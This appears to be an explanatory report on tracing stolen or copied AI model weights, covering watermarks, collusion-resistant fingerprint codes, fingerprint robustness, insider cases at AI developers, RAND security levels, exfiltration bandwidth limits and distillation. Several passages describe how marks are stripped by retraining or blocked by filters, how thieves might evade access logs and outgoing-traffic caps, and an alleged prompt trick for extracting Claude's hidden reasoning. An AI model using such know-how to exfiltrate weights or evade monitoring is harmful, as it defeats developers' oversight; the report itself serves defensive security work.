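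According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chicago Man Arrested for Criminal Copyright Infringement* (2004), agents found hundreds of screeners and copying equipment at Sprague's home. Sprague pleaded guilty to copying and distributing more than 200 screeners. The Academy's board voted unanimously to expel Caridi (Los Angeles Times's *Academy ousts actor involved in ‘screener’ flap* (2004)). A court later ordered him to pay Warner Bros. the maximum damages of $150,000 for each of two films (Warner Bros.'s *Carmine Caridi, Motion Picture Academy Member Who Handed Over His Awards Screeners* (2004)).

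The mark identified the copy, and the studios' list of recipients linked it to Caridi. His confession then established who had passed it on. Sprague said he had given copies to a third person, not named in the complaint, in exchange for free use of a shipping account. The mark could not show who had uploaded the films, because every copy made from Caridi's tape carried the same mark.

A 2015 case shows how much depended on the confession. The FBI traced a pirated copy of *The Hateful Eight* to a screener addressed to Andrew Kosove, co-head of the film company Alcon Entertainment. Kosove said he had never received the disc or known of its delivery, according to TheWrap's *FBI Traces Pirated ‘Hateful Eight’ Screener to Alcon Executive*. An office assistant had signed for it, according to Engadget's *Leaked 'Hateful Eight' DVD screener linked to Hollywood exec* (2015). Kosove's reply could be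 true, because the mark identified the disc but not the person who copied it.

### Recipients who combine their copies

Someone with a single marked copy does not know where the mark is, but two recipients can look for it by comparing their copies, because any difference is probably part of a mark. Suppose the imaginary developer Alder writes a different string of ones and zeros into the weights it sends to each of its 40 research partners. Partner 17's string begins 101100 and partner 23's begins 110101. The two partners find that their copies differ in the second, third and sixth places, and produce a blend that begins 111100. This matches neither of their strings, but it might match an innocent partner's. Researchers call this method a *collusion attack*.

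In 2003 the mathematician Gábor Tardos published a code that can identify at least one colluder, with a very small chance of accusing an innocent recipient. Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues, in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*, describe how it works:

1. For each place in the string, the owner secretly draws a probability *p*, usually close to 0 or 1.
2. Each recipient's copy gets a 1 in that place with probability *p*, and otherwise a 0.
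3. When a pirated copy appears, the owner looks at every place where it has a 1. Recipients who also have a 1 there gain √((1 − p) ÷ p) points, and those with a 0 lose √(p ÷ (1 − p)) points.
4. The owner accuses anyone whose total passes a threshold.

If *p* is 0.1, a recipient with a 1 gains 3 points and a recipient with a 0 loses a third of a point. An innocent recipient has a 10 percent chance of gaining 3 points and a 90 percent chance of losing a third of a point, which averages to zero. The colluders' totals tend to rise because they had to build the pirated string from their own strings. They cannot avoid this by choosing the pieces carefully, as long as they cannot alter the places where all their copies agree.

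The string has to be long enough for the guilty totals to stand out. Tardos's original length is

length in bits = 100 × c² × ln(1 ÷ ε), with the logarithm rounded up

where *c* is the largest number of colluders the code must withstand and *ε* is the chance of accusing a particular innocent recipient. For 10 colluders and a chance of one in a million, the logarithm is 13.8, which rounds up to 14, and the length is 100 × 100 × 14 = 140,000 bits. For 20 colluders, it is 560,000 bits. With 40 partners, the chance of accusing any innocent partner at all would be at most about one in 25,000.

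A film is too short to hold such a string. Škorić and colleagues put the capacity of a typical video system at about seven bits a minute, or 840 bits in a two-hour film. At that rate, 140,000 bits would require 333 hours of video. Caridi leaked repeatedly, so the film studios could combine the evidence from several films, but a developer may get only one leaked file to examine.

Tardos's string was longer than necessary. In the example, his threshold is 2,800 points, while an innocent recipient's total would typically be within about 374 points of zero. Škorić and colleagues estimated that a string about a fifth as long would be enough, which is roughly 27,300 bits here. Later work reduced the length to about 2c² ln *n*, where *n* is the number of recipients, according to *Nearest neighbor decoding for Tardos fingerprinting codes* (2019). That is about 2,800 bits for 10 colluders among a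 million recipients. The shorter lengths rest on approximations, and they still grow with the square of the number of colluders.

Model weights contain billions of numbers, enough to hold any of these strings. The harder problem is that the codes depend on colluders being able to change only the places where their copies differ. Retraining can alter every number in a model, including those that carry a mark the colluders have not found. A suitable code therefore protects against colluders who compare their copies, but the method of writing it into the weights has to withstand retraining and any other changes.

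Researchers have tested such codes mainly in *federated learning*, in which several organisations train one model together without pooling their data, and each receives a copy. In *BlackCATT* (2026), giving each participant's copy its own mark was not enough to trace a leak after participants had combined their copies. BlackCATT instead assigns the marks using a Tardos code. The paper points out that colluders cannot reliably estimate their chance of detection, so the marks may deter some leaks even if they sometimes fail. It also warns that a participant might leak a copy from an earlier round of training, which would perform worse but have a weaker mark.

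### Three ways to recognise a model

*A mark written into the weights* is the closest equivalent to the mark in a film. In one common design, the developer chooses a string of bits and makes a secret list of random numbers for each bit. To read a bit, the developer multiplies the weights by the numbers on that bit's list and adds up the results. A positive total means 1 and a negative total means 0. Before releasing the model, the developer adjusts the weights slightly until the totals spell out the string.

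An unrelated model has an even chance of matching each bit, so its chance of matching all of a 64-bit string is one in 2⁶⁴, or about one in 18 quintillion. The evidence remains strong even if some of the string is damaged, because an unrelated model has only a one-in-3.6-billion chance of matching at least 56 of the 64 bits. The developer needs the full weights to read the string, so it usually can't use this test on a model that somebody else offers only as an online service.

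*A planted secret question with an odd answer* is a version of the secret phrase that Banerjee suggested, and it also works on an online service. Instructional Fingerprinting (2024) uses questions made of rare fragments of text and mixes them with ordinary conversations during training. Chain & Hash, from the same year, uses more natural questions and links each one to its answer with a hash function, a calculation whose result nobody can practically control.

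The hash function protects against dishonest developers. Without it, a company could falsely claim a rival's model by asking it thousands of questions, picking out a few peculiar answers and saying it had planted them. The hash function determines the answers from the questions by a fixed calculation, so the company can't choose answers after seeing what the rival's model produces.

Some newer methods plant longer texts. In *EverTracer* (Xu, Han and Xing, 2025), the developer trains the model on 100 ordinary news texts. To test a suspect model, the developer checks whether it assigns each text an unusually high probability compared with slightly reworded versions. The developer then subtracts the result for a reference model trained on other texts from the same source, because any model can assign a high probability to common phrases. In one test, this subtraction raised the share of planted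 texts recognised from 12 to 79 percent. The method works through an online service only if the service reveals the probabilities behind its answers.

Xu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *KinGuard*, describe a fingerprint that can be checked using only a model's answers. They invented two families with six members in total, wrote more than 300 short texts about them and trained a model on the texts. To test a suspect model, they give it the first half of a text and measure how closely its continuation resembles the original second half.

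*A comparison of internal patterns* requires no planting. The simplest version compares the two sets of weights directly. REEF, a method from 2024, instead feeds the same texts to both models and records the numbers that each produces internally. For each model, it calculates how similarly the model represents every pair of texts, which gives a table of similarities. It then compares the two tables:

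score = overlap(A, B) ÷ √(overlap(A, A) × overlap(B, B))

The overlap is the sum of the products of matching entries in two tables, after adjusting the tables for their averages. A score of 1 means the models group the texts in the same way. Reordering a model's internal units changes the file but not the score.

Models also have recognisable patterns in their answers. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) looks for shared mistakes, much as a teacher might when two pupils hand in the same wrong answers. It uses multiple-choice questions that the original model answers wrongly but consistently and confidently, and that an unrelated model seldom answers the same way.

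In one example using Qwen-2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, selecting the questions made it easier to tell a retrained version from a separately trained model. On 40 random questions, a version retrained to follow instructions gave the same answer as the original 32 times, but a separately trained Alibaba model also did so 21 times. On 40 selected questions, the retrained version matched the original 39 times and the other model matched it 10 times.

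| Test | Access needed to the suspect model | Planted in advance? | Level of tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark in the weights | Full weights | Yes | Model, or copy if each copy has its own mark |
| Secret questions (Instructional Fingerprinting, Chain & Hash) | Answers only | Yes | Model, or copy if each copy has its own questions |
| Planted news texts (EverTracer) | Output probabilities | Yes | Model |
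| Planted family stories (KinGuard) | Answers only | Yes | Model |
| Internal patterns (REEF) | Full weights | No | Model or a relative |
| Shared mistakes (Stemma) | Answers only | No | Model or a relative |

Most of these methods were designed to show which model a suspect model came from. *ZK-Trace* (2026), a study of federated models that detect interference with satellite navigation, treats proving ownership, identifying who received a copy and surviving changes to the model as three separate abilities. Comparing natural patterns cannot identify the recipient, because all exact copies have the same patterns.

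### Whether a mark survives changes to the model

To test a mark, researchers usually plant it, change the model and see how much of the mark remains. In the EverTracer study, the changes included further training on three public collections of 6,000 to 52,000 examples, pruning (deleting weights to make the model smaller) and merging with another model. The KinGuard study used the same three collections. Both also tested ProFlingo, which plants nothing but searches for strange prompts that draw a distinctive answer from the original model. These are the results for Meta's LLaMA 2 with 7 billion parameters:

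| Method | Score before changes | After further training | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Chain & Hash | 90% | 0% | 30–70% |
| ProFlingo | 100% | 74–100% | 2–24% |
| EverTracer, with one set of news texts | 98% | 76–79% | 13–72% |
| KinGuard | 100% | 62–98% | Not reported |

KinGuard's results are weaker than they look in the table, because its score is on a different scale. For most of the other methods, the score is the share of secret questions that still draw the planted answer, and for EverTracer it is the share of planted texts recognised. KinGuard's score is the chance that a planted text gets a better result than an unplanted one, so guessing would give about 50 percent. After further training, KinGuard's lowest score was 62 percent, barely above the 55 percent for an unmarked LLaMA 2.

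The zeros for the two older methods also call for some caution because they come from researchers promoting a rival method. The EverTracer paper acknowledges that its results for Instructional Fingerprinting differ from those originally published. KinGuard is not an independent check, because the two papers have the same first author and report identical figures for the older methods on LLaMA 2.

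The results also vary with the model. Instructional Fingerprinting kept 75 to 100 percent of its planted answers after further training of a Mistral model, but none on LLaMA 3. EverTracer's score ranged from 15 to 98 percent depending on the model, the planted texts and the training. Chain & Hash scored zero in all 12 of these tests.

In the merging tests, Chain & Hash was much weaker even when the marked model made up 70 percent of the merged model. Xu and colleagues could still detect EverTracer's texts when the marked model made up only 10 percent. KinGuard's score stayed near 100 percent when its developers merged a marked LLaMA 2 with a model trained for mathematics. This is encouraging for cases like NovelAI, although the weights stolen there were from an image model and these tests used language models.

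Quantisation, which the leaked copy of Miqu had undergone, seems less damaging. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), which generates a mark's weights from a text description, reports that its marks remained effective after quantisation and that most survived further training. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), which compares methods that don't require a planted mark, reports that REEF's similarity scores stayed relatively high after quantisation. It also reports that extensive further training sharply reduced the scores of two methods that compare weights directly, while a newer method, TrFP, scored close to 1 on every retrained model. These scores show durability but not accuracy, because an accurate method must also give unrelated models much lower scores.

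A developer may still detect a copy when the survival rate is low. In EverTracer's worst result, the test recognised 15 of the 100 planted texts. The threshold allows about 5 percent of unplanted texts to pass, so an unrelated model should pass on about five. If the results for each text are independent, an unrelated model would pass on 15 or more only about once in 7,400 attempts. A score of 15 would therefore be good evidence against one suspect model, but weak evidence if the developer had searched thousands of models to find it.

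Most of these experiments test changes that an ordinary user might make. But a thief who knows about the mark can try to remove it, or run the model behind a filter that blocks suspicious questions. In the KinGuard study, a tool for finding planted answers exposed all the Instructional Fingerprinting marks and half of the Chain & Hash marks, but none of KinGuard's. According to the EverTracer paper, nobody had yet systematically studied attacks designed to erase memorised texts like those EverTracer plants. The survival rates are therefore a better guide to how often marks survive careless copying than to a capable thief's chance of escaping detection.

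### Thousands of secret questions

A developer may be able to use a secret question only once. When the developer puts it to a suspect service, the operator can record the question and block it. If the developer has to reveal the question to prove its claim, every other operator can block it too. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, therefore tried to plant as many questions as possible.

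Researchers fingerprinted a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters by training it to give chosen answers to 24,576 questions, and reported little loss of performance. Earlier methods could plant only a few hundred before performance suffered significantly. The researchers had a language model write natural-sounding questions. For each answer, they avoided the words the Llama model was most likely to give and picked one that was slightly less likely. Completely random answers would have been more distinctive, but training the model to give thousands of them would have damaged its other abilities. Many of the planted answers survived further training.

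More questions also reduce the risk of a false match. Suppose the developer asks *M* questions and claims the model if more than *m* answers match. It chose each answer secretly at random from *k* candidates, so an unrelated model has at most a 1 in *k* chance of giving it. The chance of a false match is then no higher than

exp(−(2 ÷ M) × (m − M ÷ k)²)

Nasery and colleagues used three candidates. If the developer asks 10 questions and requires more than six matches, the formula allows a false-match rate of up to 24 percent. If it asks 100 and requires more than 60, the same proportion, the limit falls to about one in 1.5 million. At 100 questions per test, 24,576 questions would be enough for 245 tests without repeating a question.

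The developer can also give each recipient a copy with a different set of questions, then identify a copy by querying it through an online service. Nasery and colleagues argue that a large supply of questions helps against collusion, because the developer can share some of them between groups of recipients. If each of the 24,576 questions could carry one bit of a Tardos code, the shortened version of the code would withstand about nine colluders, with a one-in-a-million chance of accusing a particular innocent recipient. This estimate assumes that all the answers survive, but heavy retraining would erase some of them.

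None of this works on a model that a thief uses in private, but investigators who seize the machine can read a mark directly from the file.

### When the accused developer has another explanation

Suppose a company, Alder, accuses a rival, Birch, of copying its model's weights because Birch's model makes many of the same mistakes. Birch could give several innocent explanations for the shared mistakes.

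The other company might say that it and Alder both started from the same open-weight model. Stemma would not settle this, because Zhang and colleagues count two models as related if they are linked through derivation. NovelAI would have had the same problem with other models derived from Stable Diffusion. Alder would need evidence of something it had added after the shared starting point, such as its own mark. It could also check whether the two models resemble each other more closely than either resembles the open-weight original.

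Birch might instead say that both companies trained on much of the same public text. Similar training can produce some agreement, which may help explain the 21 matches out of 40 for the separately trained Alibaba model. Model Provenance Testing accounts for this by checking whether the suspect agrees with the original significantly more often than a set of independently trained models does. If those models agree with Alder's on 40 to 55 percent of prompts, a rate of 54 percent for Birch's model would be unremarkable, but 90 percent would be hard to explain. The test's reliability depends on the choice of independent models, which should include some trained on similar material.

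A third reply would be that Alder copied Birch. A high similarity score for internal patterns doesn't show which model came first. Dated training records would help, as would a mark that Alder could prove it chose before Birch released its model. A later section discusses who might keep a register of such marks.

Even if Alder shows that Birch has its weights, Birch may not be the thief. It could have bought the model from a supplier without knowing where it came from. If the mark belongs to partner 17's copy, the partner could reply that Alder knows all 40 strings and could have written that one into the file itself. *ZK-Trace* tries to reduce the need to trust one party by combining the marks with cryptographic credentials. In the Caridi case, the studios also knew every mark, but Caridi's confession and the tapes at Sprague's house made a false accusation very unlikely.

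### False matches among millions of models

A test that works well on a single suspect may be almost useless for searching a large collection. Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma on 770 pairs of models. It found 87.8 percent of the related pairs at a setting that wrongly matched 1 percent of the unrelated ones. It found 93.5 percent of the related pairs in a second set of 1,260, which varied how the operators ran the models. These are good results, but the researchers assumed that nobody had altered a model to evade the test.

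Now suppose Alder applies the test to every model on a site that hosts 2 million, of which 500 contain its weights:

| | Models | Flagged by the test |
|---|---|---|
| Contain Alder's weights | 500 | 439 |
| Unrelated to Alder | 1,999,500 | 19,995 |
| Total | 2,000,000 | 20,434 |

The test flags 20,434 models, but about 20,000 of them are false matches and only 2 percent are real copies. Alder cannot send takedown notices for all of them based on this test. If it published the total as a count of stolen copies, it would overstate the problem about fortyfold.

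Alder could try to correct the total by subtracting the expected false matches:

estimated copies = (models flagged − false-match rate × models tested) ÷ (detection rate − false-match rate)

With the figures above, the formula gives (20,434 − 20,000) ÷ (0.878 − 0.01) = 500, the correct number of copies. But the correction works only if Alder knows the false-match rate very precisely. If the true rate on this site were 0.9 percent instead of 1 percent, the test would flag about 18,435 models, and the formula would give minus 1,800 copies.

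Alder would do better to check the flagged models with a second, independent test. If that test had a false-match rate of one in 10,000, Alder would expect about two false matches to remain. For models that anyone can download, the second test could look for a mark in the weights, which is more decisive than any comparison of answers. The tests have to be independent because shared training data might lead two different comparisons of answers to falsely flag the same model.

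Very low false-match rates are also difficult to confirm by experiment. The first Stemma set included fewer than 770 unrelated pairs, so a rate of 1 percent means at most seven false matches. To be 95 percent confident that a test's rate was below one in 2 million, researchers would need to compare about 6 million pairs of unrelated models with no false matches. Planted marks avoid much of this difficulty because the developer chooses them at random and can calculate the chance of a coincidence. If a model leaked without a mark, the developer must rely on measured error rates, and a search of millions of models can at best produce a list of models to investigate.

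## Break-ins and insiders at AI developers, and what access logs can show

A mark or a fingerprint is useful only after someone has found a suspect model. Before that, a developer has to rely on its own records of who read the weights and what left its network. Little public evidence exists about losses at the large developers, and none of it establishes a theft of weights. The known cases involve documents, conversations and access to hosted models. One of them, at Google, went to trial, and the court papers describe in detail what the company's logs recorded and what they missed.

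### How Google discovered Linwei Ding's copying

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. He worked on software that helps AI chips run efficiently, so he had permission to read confidential documents about Google's data centres. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) alleged that he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account on Google's cloud service. According to prosecutors, he pasted the files' contents into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him evade immediate detection.

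Google already kept extensive logs. It recorded certain data transfers, including those to file-sharing services, as well as logins, internet addresses and the times when employees scanned their badges. Software and human analysts regularly checked these records for suspicious patterns, such as someone logging in from one place while their badge opened a door in another. The indictment gives this sequence of events:

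| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | Ding begins uploading files to his first personal account |
| 2 May 2023 | He makes the last of these uploads |
| 2 December 2023 | He uploads more files to a second personal account, and Google detects it |
| 8 December 2023 | He tells an investigator that he wanted evidence of his work, and signs a statement that he has deleted everything |
| 26 December 2023 | He resigns |
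| 29 December 2023 | Google learns that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a Chinese start-up. It searches his network history and finds the earlier uploads |
| 13 January 2024 | The FBI searches his accounts and finds the files |

Google had a record of the first upload but did not notice it for 19 months. Routine monitoring missed it, and the first alert in December did not lead investigators to it. They found it only after learning about the start-up, which gave them a reason to search further back.

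The badge records were misleading too. While Ding was in China, another employee scanned his badge at the entrance to his American office, so an accurate record of the scan made it look as if Ding was there. Google discovered this only by watching camera footage.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes the secrets as covering Google's chips, a networking card and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. The secrets did not include model weights. In August the judge upheld the trade-secret convictions but threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction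 for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

Ding was sentenced to 12 months less a day in prison and had to pay more than $189,000 in restitution, NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reported. He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Investigators established what left Google and who took it, but not that he took it for a state. A tally of AI thefts for governments would have included Ding in February 2026 and had to remove him in August.

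### Unauthorised access to Mythos, a hidden recorder and Anthropic's Slack

The three other cases date from 2026, and no court has ruled on the facts of any of them. In the Mythos case described earlier, an unauthorised group allegedly used Anthropic's model through a supplier's systems, without a copy of the weights. If so, the host's request logs could show which account the group used and what it asked the model.

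On 30 September, OpenAI staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Prosecutors charged an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. The room had no security camera when somebody installed the recorder, but cameras elsewhere showed Alfozan near the room nearly a dozen times, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Staff later found a similar recorder in an unattended bag that also held his wallet and identification.

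National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* adds that later footage allegedly showed Alfozan checking behind the television. Prosecutors also cited questions about building and hiding recorders, asked from a chatbot account linked to his wife. This is substantial evidence about who planted the device, but the charge remains unproved. The complaint does not establish that the Saudi government took part. A court filing says a Saudi royal had tried to recruit Alfozan for a new AI venture, according to a Reuters investigation carried by NDTV. His lawyer denies any foreign plot, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026).

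In late October the security start-up Cathedral Systems said it had broken into Anthropic's systems and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. The newsletter thezvi described the intruders as testers who had exploited weaknesses in third-party systems. Anthropic told Reuters that the data accessed "included" some business contacts and basic user account records, which may not be a complete list. Anthropic did not confirm or deny in that statement that Cathedral had read discussions of its models.

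| Case | Established or acknowledged | Alleged or disputed | Were weights taken? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding at Google | A jury found that he stole trade secrets | That he meant to benefit the Chinese government | None among the secrets in the case |
| Mythos at Anthropic | Anthropic was investigating a report of access through a supplier | That a group had used the model since its release | The claims concerned use of the model, not copying |
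| Recorder at OpenAI | OpenAI found the device and dismissed an employee | That Alfozan planted it, and any foreign involvement | OpenAI reported no indications of it |
| Slack at Anthropic | Somebody obtained contacts and account records | That Cathedral read discussions of sensitive model details | Neither company reported it |

Two other break-ins at OpenAI follow the same pattern. In 2023 an outsider took details about GPT-4, and OpenAI said the intruder had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. In July 2026 three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. They then reached some internal systems, including the repository that holds most of OpenAI's code. OpenAI told Reuters that this repository does not contain model weights.

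The closest report to a theft of weights concerns Fireworks AI, a smaller company that runs models for other businesses. In early October 2026 it disclosed that intruders had used its internal credentials to enter customers' accounts. In some cases they reached "partially created" AI models, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which summarizes a Bloomberg report. UNN does not say whether the intruders copied any models or whose models they were. If a developer's weights were on a hosting company's servers, the developer's own logs might not show a break-in there.

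### What a statement of "no indications" is worth

After the recorder case, OpenAI said that "at this time" it had "no indications of this individual inappropriately accessing or exfiltrating" weights, source code or customer data. (Exfiltrating data means moving it out of a network without permission.) The statement covers only one employee and could change as the investigation continues. Because it says "inappropriately", it may also exclude files he had permission to read. Ding's offence, for example, was what he did with Google documents he had permission to read.

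OpenAI did not say which records it had checked, so "no indications" could mean that it searched complete records and found nothing, or that it had few records to search. There is no reason to think it was hiding a theft, and two weeks after finding the recorder it could hardly have given a stronger assurance. But Google could have made a similar statement about Ding in mid-December 2023. It knew about his recent uploads and had his signed assurance that he had deleted the files, but it did not yet know about the 500 files he had taken earlier.

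How much reassurance a clean search gives depends on how likely the records were to reveal a theft:

chance of theft after a clean search = p × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − p × d)

Here *p* is the chance of a theft before the search, and *d* is the chance that the search would find one. The formula assumes that an innocent employee never triggers a false alarm. Suppose investigators think there is a 2 percent chance that a dismissed employee copied the weights. The company could issue the same statement after any search that finds nothing, but such a search lowers the chance to 0.1 percent if the records would reveal 95 percent of such thefts, and only to 1.6 percent if they would reveal 20 percent.

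For the statement to be strong evidence, the developer would need several kinds of record:

| Record | What it would show | How a thief might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| A list of every stored copy, including backups and partly trained versions | Where somebody could have copied the weights | Copy a forgotten backup |
| Every read of the files, with the account, machine, time and amount of data | Who or what read the whole model | Use an automatic program that reads the files as part of its normal work |
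| Outgoing traffic from those machines, by destination and volume | Whether enough data left to contain the model | Carry it out on a drive |
| The person behind each account | Who was responsible for a read | Use a shared login or a colleague's laptop |

The developer must also keep these records long enough. If Google had deleted its network history after a year, it would have lost the evidence of Ding's early uploads. The person under investigation must not be able to alter the records, which a later section discusses. Someone must also search the records for the right kind of activity. A search for large transfers might catch a copied model, but it would probably miss a few hundred PDF files.

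Rather than guess *d*, a developer can also measure it by creating a dummy file as large as its real weights, asking trusted staff to smuggle it out without warning the security team, and counting how many attempts the team catches. Even 20 catches in 20 attempts would leave some doubt, because a team with a true detection rate of 86 percent would catch 20 in a row about 5 percent of the time. The result would also apply only to the methods the testers tried.

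### RAND's attack routes and security levels

RAND (2024), the most detailed public study of how someone might steal weights, drew on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 from leading AI companies, and identified 38 distinct routes. An attacker might run malicious code on the developer's machines, use stolen passwords, defeat the system that controls access, tamper with equipment before delivery, enter the building, or bribe or threaten an employee. A log of who opened the weights would help against some of these routes, but much less against an attacker who controlled the machine that wrote the log.

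RAND also defined five security levels, each named for the strongest class of attacker that it should probably stop:

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur |
| 2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider |
| 4 | An ordinary operation by a state with strong cyber forces |
| 5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states |

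Each level comes with an example of a security system that would roughly achieve it. The levels are therefore a way to compare defences with threats, and a developer does not reach one just by adopting a few of its measures.

RAND's later study of know-how, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, uses a separate scale and lists 44 routes to obtaining it. The researchers suggest that a developer might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its know-how at level 2, and note that weights can be kept on a few secured servers but know-how cannot. The experts they consulted thought that even weak attackers could often get know-how through people. This may partly explain why the known cases involve documents, Slack channels and a conference room. Investigators may also miss thefts of weights more often, and the known cases cannot show which explanation is right.

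### Controls that leave evidence

Several of RAND's recommendations would both hinder a thief and improve the developer's records. RAND advised developers to keep all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems and to let fewer people reach them. Suppose 500 employees at the imaginary developer Alder can open the weights, and together they do so 2,000 times a week. A thief's read would be one entry among 2,000 in the access log. If Alder limits access to ten employees, and together they need the full file five times a week, a security officer can ask about every read.

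RAND pointed out that most uses of a model do not require free access to the complete weight file. Most employees can therefore work through an interface that runs the model without releasing its weights. Any request to read the whole file is then unusual enough to investigate.

Automatic reads are harder to check because every server that runs a model has to load the weights, so a large service may produce thousands of legitimate full reads. Alder could compare each read with its list of servers due to start, and investigate any read by a machine that did not then begin answering requests. An intruder who controlled a genuine server could still copy the weights after the server had loaded them. RAND therefore also recommended *confidential computing*, which uses special hardware to protect data while a computer is working on it.

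Requiring two people to approve each full read of the weights adds a second name and a stated reason to the record. An insider would then have to persuade or deceive a colleague, or take over the colleague's account. If the weights later turned up elsewhere, investigators would have a short list of approved reads to check. However, a busy colleague may approve requests without checking them, and the rule does nothing against an attacker who can bypass the approval system.

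### How long a trillion numbers take to leave

The size of the weights allows another defence, a limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. The time needed to send a model is

seconds = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ link speed in bits per second

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 10 megabits (10 million bits) a second, it takes 800,000 seconds, or about 9.3 days, to leave. A thief can shorten this by storing each number in 4 bits instead of 8, which halves the file but costs some accuracy, or by finding a faster link:

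| Speed of the outgoing link | 8 bits per parameter (1 terabyte) | 4 bits per parameter (0.5 terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 4.6 days |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 11 hours |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 7 minutes |

Link speed affects transfer time more than compression does. Going from 10 megabits per second to 1 gigabit per second makes the transfer a hundred times faster, while 4-bit storage makes it only twice as fast. A thief who compresses the file inside the developer's network also has to read it and run a large job there, and the logs may record either step.

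At 10 megabits a second, a security team that reviews its traffic every three days could stop the transfer of even the smaller file before it finishes. At 10 gigabits, only an automatic block would be fast enough. A thief who hid the data in ordinary traffic by using only 1 percent of the 10-megabit link would need about two and a half years to transfer the full terabyte, by which time the model would probably be out of date.

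A low limit is practical for some services because text takes up little space. At six characters a word, 10 megabits a second is enough to send about 200,000 words a second. The largest services may need more, and images, audio and video take up far more space than text. If Alder gave 20 groups of servers a separate 10-megabit limit each, a thief with access to all 20 could send the terabyte in 11 hours, so Alder would also need to monitor their combined traffic. Researchers also move weights between data centres over fast connections, and a thief could use any of these to get round the limit.

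RAND favoured physical limits, such as a cable or device that cannot carry more than a set amount of data, because an intruder could change a limit set in software. But a physical limit on the network does not stop someone from removing a drive or from distilling the model, which requires only the model's answers.

### What developers report, and what outsiders could check

The large developers have publicly described their defences only in part. OpenAI told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate code stores with strict access controls and now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools. Three people familiar with its practices said it had not always done so. According to one source, a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August 2026. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it required two people to approve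 access to its weights and had introduced preliminary limits on outgoing traffic.

Former OpenAI employees doubt that security gets enough priority. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so intense. OpenAI answered that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions show the programme is working. The discovery of the recorder partly supports that claim, but someone had planted it in an executive conference room, where it had apparently been for about two days.

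No AI developer can yet be confident of stopping a determined state. RAND concluded in 2024 that protecting an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers was not yet feasible, and that the necessary measures might take five years, until about 2029, to develop and put in place. Developers have since improved their security, but attackers have also gained better AI tools. Hacktron reached OpenAI's internal code with only three researchers and a commercial model. They did not reach any weights, so this does not show that a state could steal them, but a state could use far more people, time and money.

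Outside reviewers could test many of the developers' claims without seeing the weights themselves. They could count the stored copies and the people with access, then match every full read in a randomly chosen month to an approval or a scheduled server start. They could also try to send a large dummy file past the limit on outgoing data and run the smuggling test described above. If a developer then reported "no indications" of a theft, it could add that its staff had caught, for example, 18 of 20 staged attempts. That result would be little evidence that staff could catch a state using methods the reviewers had not tried, so a clean search is least reliable for ruling out theft by the attackers who could do most with the weights.

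## Copying a model through its answers

A cap on outgoing data does little to prevent distillation, partly because a model's answers take up less space than its weights. Sixteen million answers of 1,000 words each would fill about 100 gigabytes, a tenth the size of the one-terabyte model in the earlier example. In 2026 Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government all reported large distillation campaigns against American models. They published far more figures than anyone has published on stolen weights, but in different units, and outsiders can check few of them.

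### How one model learns from another

Suppose a company called Birch wants its model to write code as well as Alder's closed model does. Birch's staff send 100,000 programming tasks to Alder's service and save the answers. They throw away the programs that don't run and train their own model on the rest. Engineers call Alder's model the teacher and Birch's the student.

The training procedure goes through each saved answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It adjusts the student's weights to reduce

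loss = −average of ln(probability the student gave to the teacher's next token)

A token the student gave a 10 percent chance adds 2.3 to the sum being averaged, and one it gave an 80 percent chance adds 0.22. After enough examples, the student tends to handle similar tasks as the teacher would. Birch's model can differ from Alder's in size and architecture.

A copier can collect a model's step-by-step reasoning as well as its finished answers. The reasoning teaches a student model how to reach an answer, so developers often hide or summarise it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that the Chinese developer DeepSeek got round this by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed answer and write it out, and that DeepSeek also had Claude mark answers against set criteria. A student model can use such marks to improve by trial and error.

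Distillation usually transfers only selected skills from a model. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which carries a Reuters investigation, says distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that blocking distillation would mainly affect post-training, which refines a model for particular tasks, while the large first stage of training depends on access to chips.

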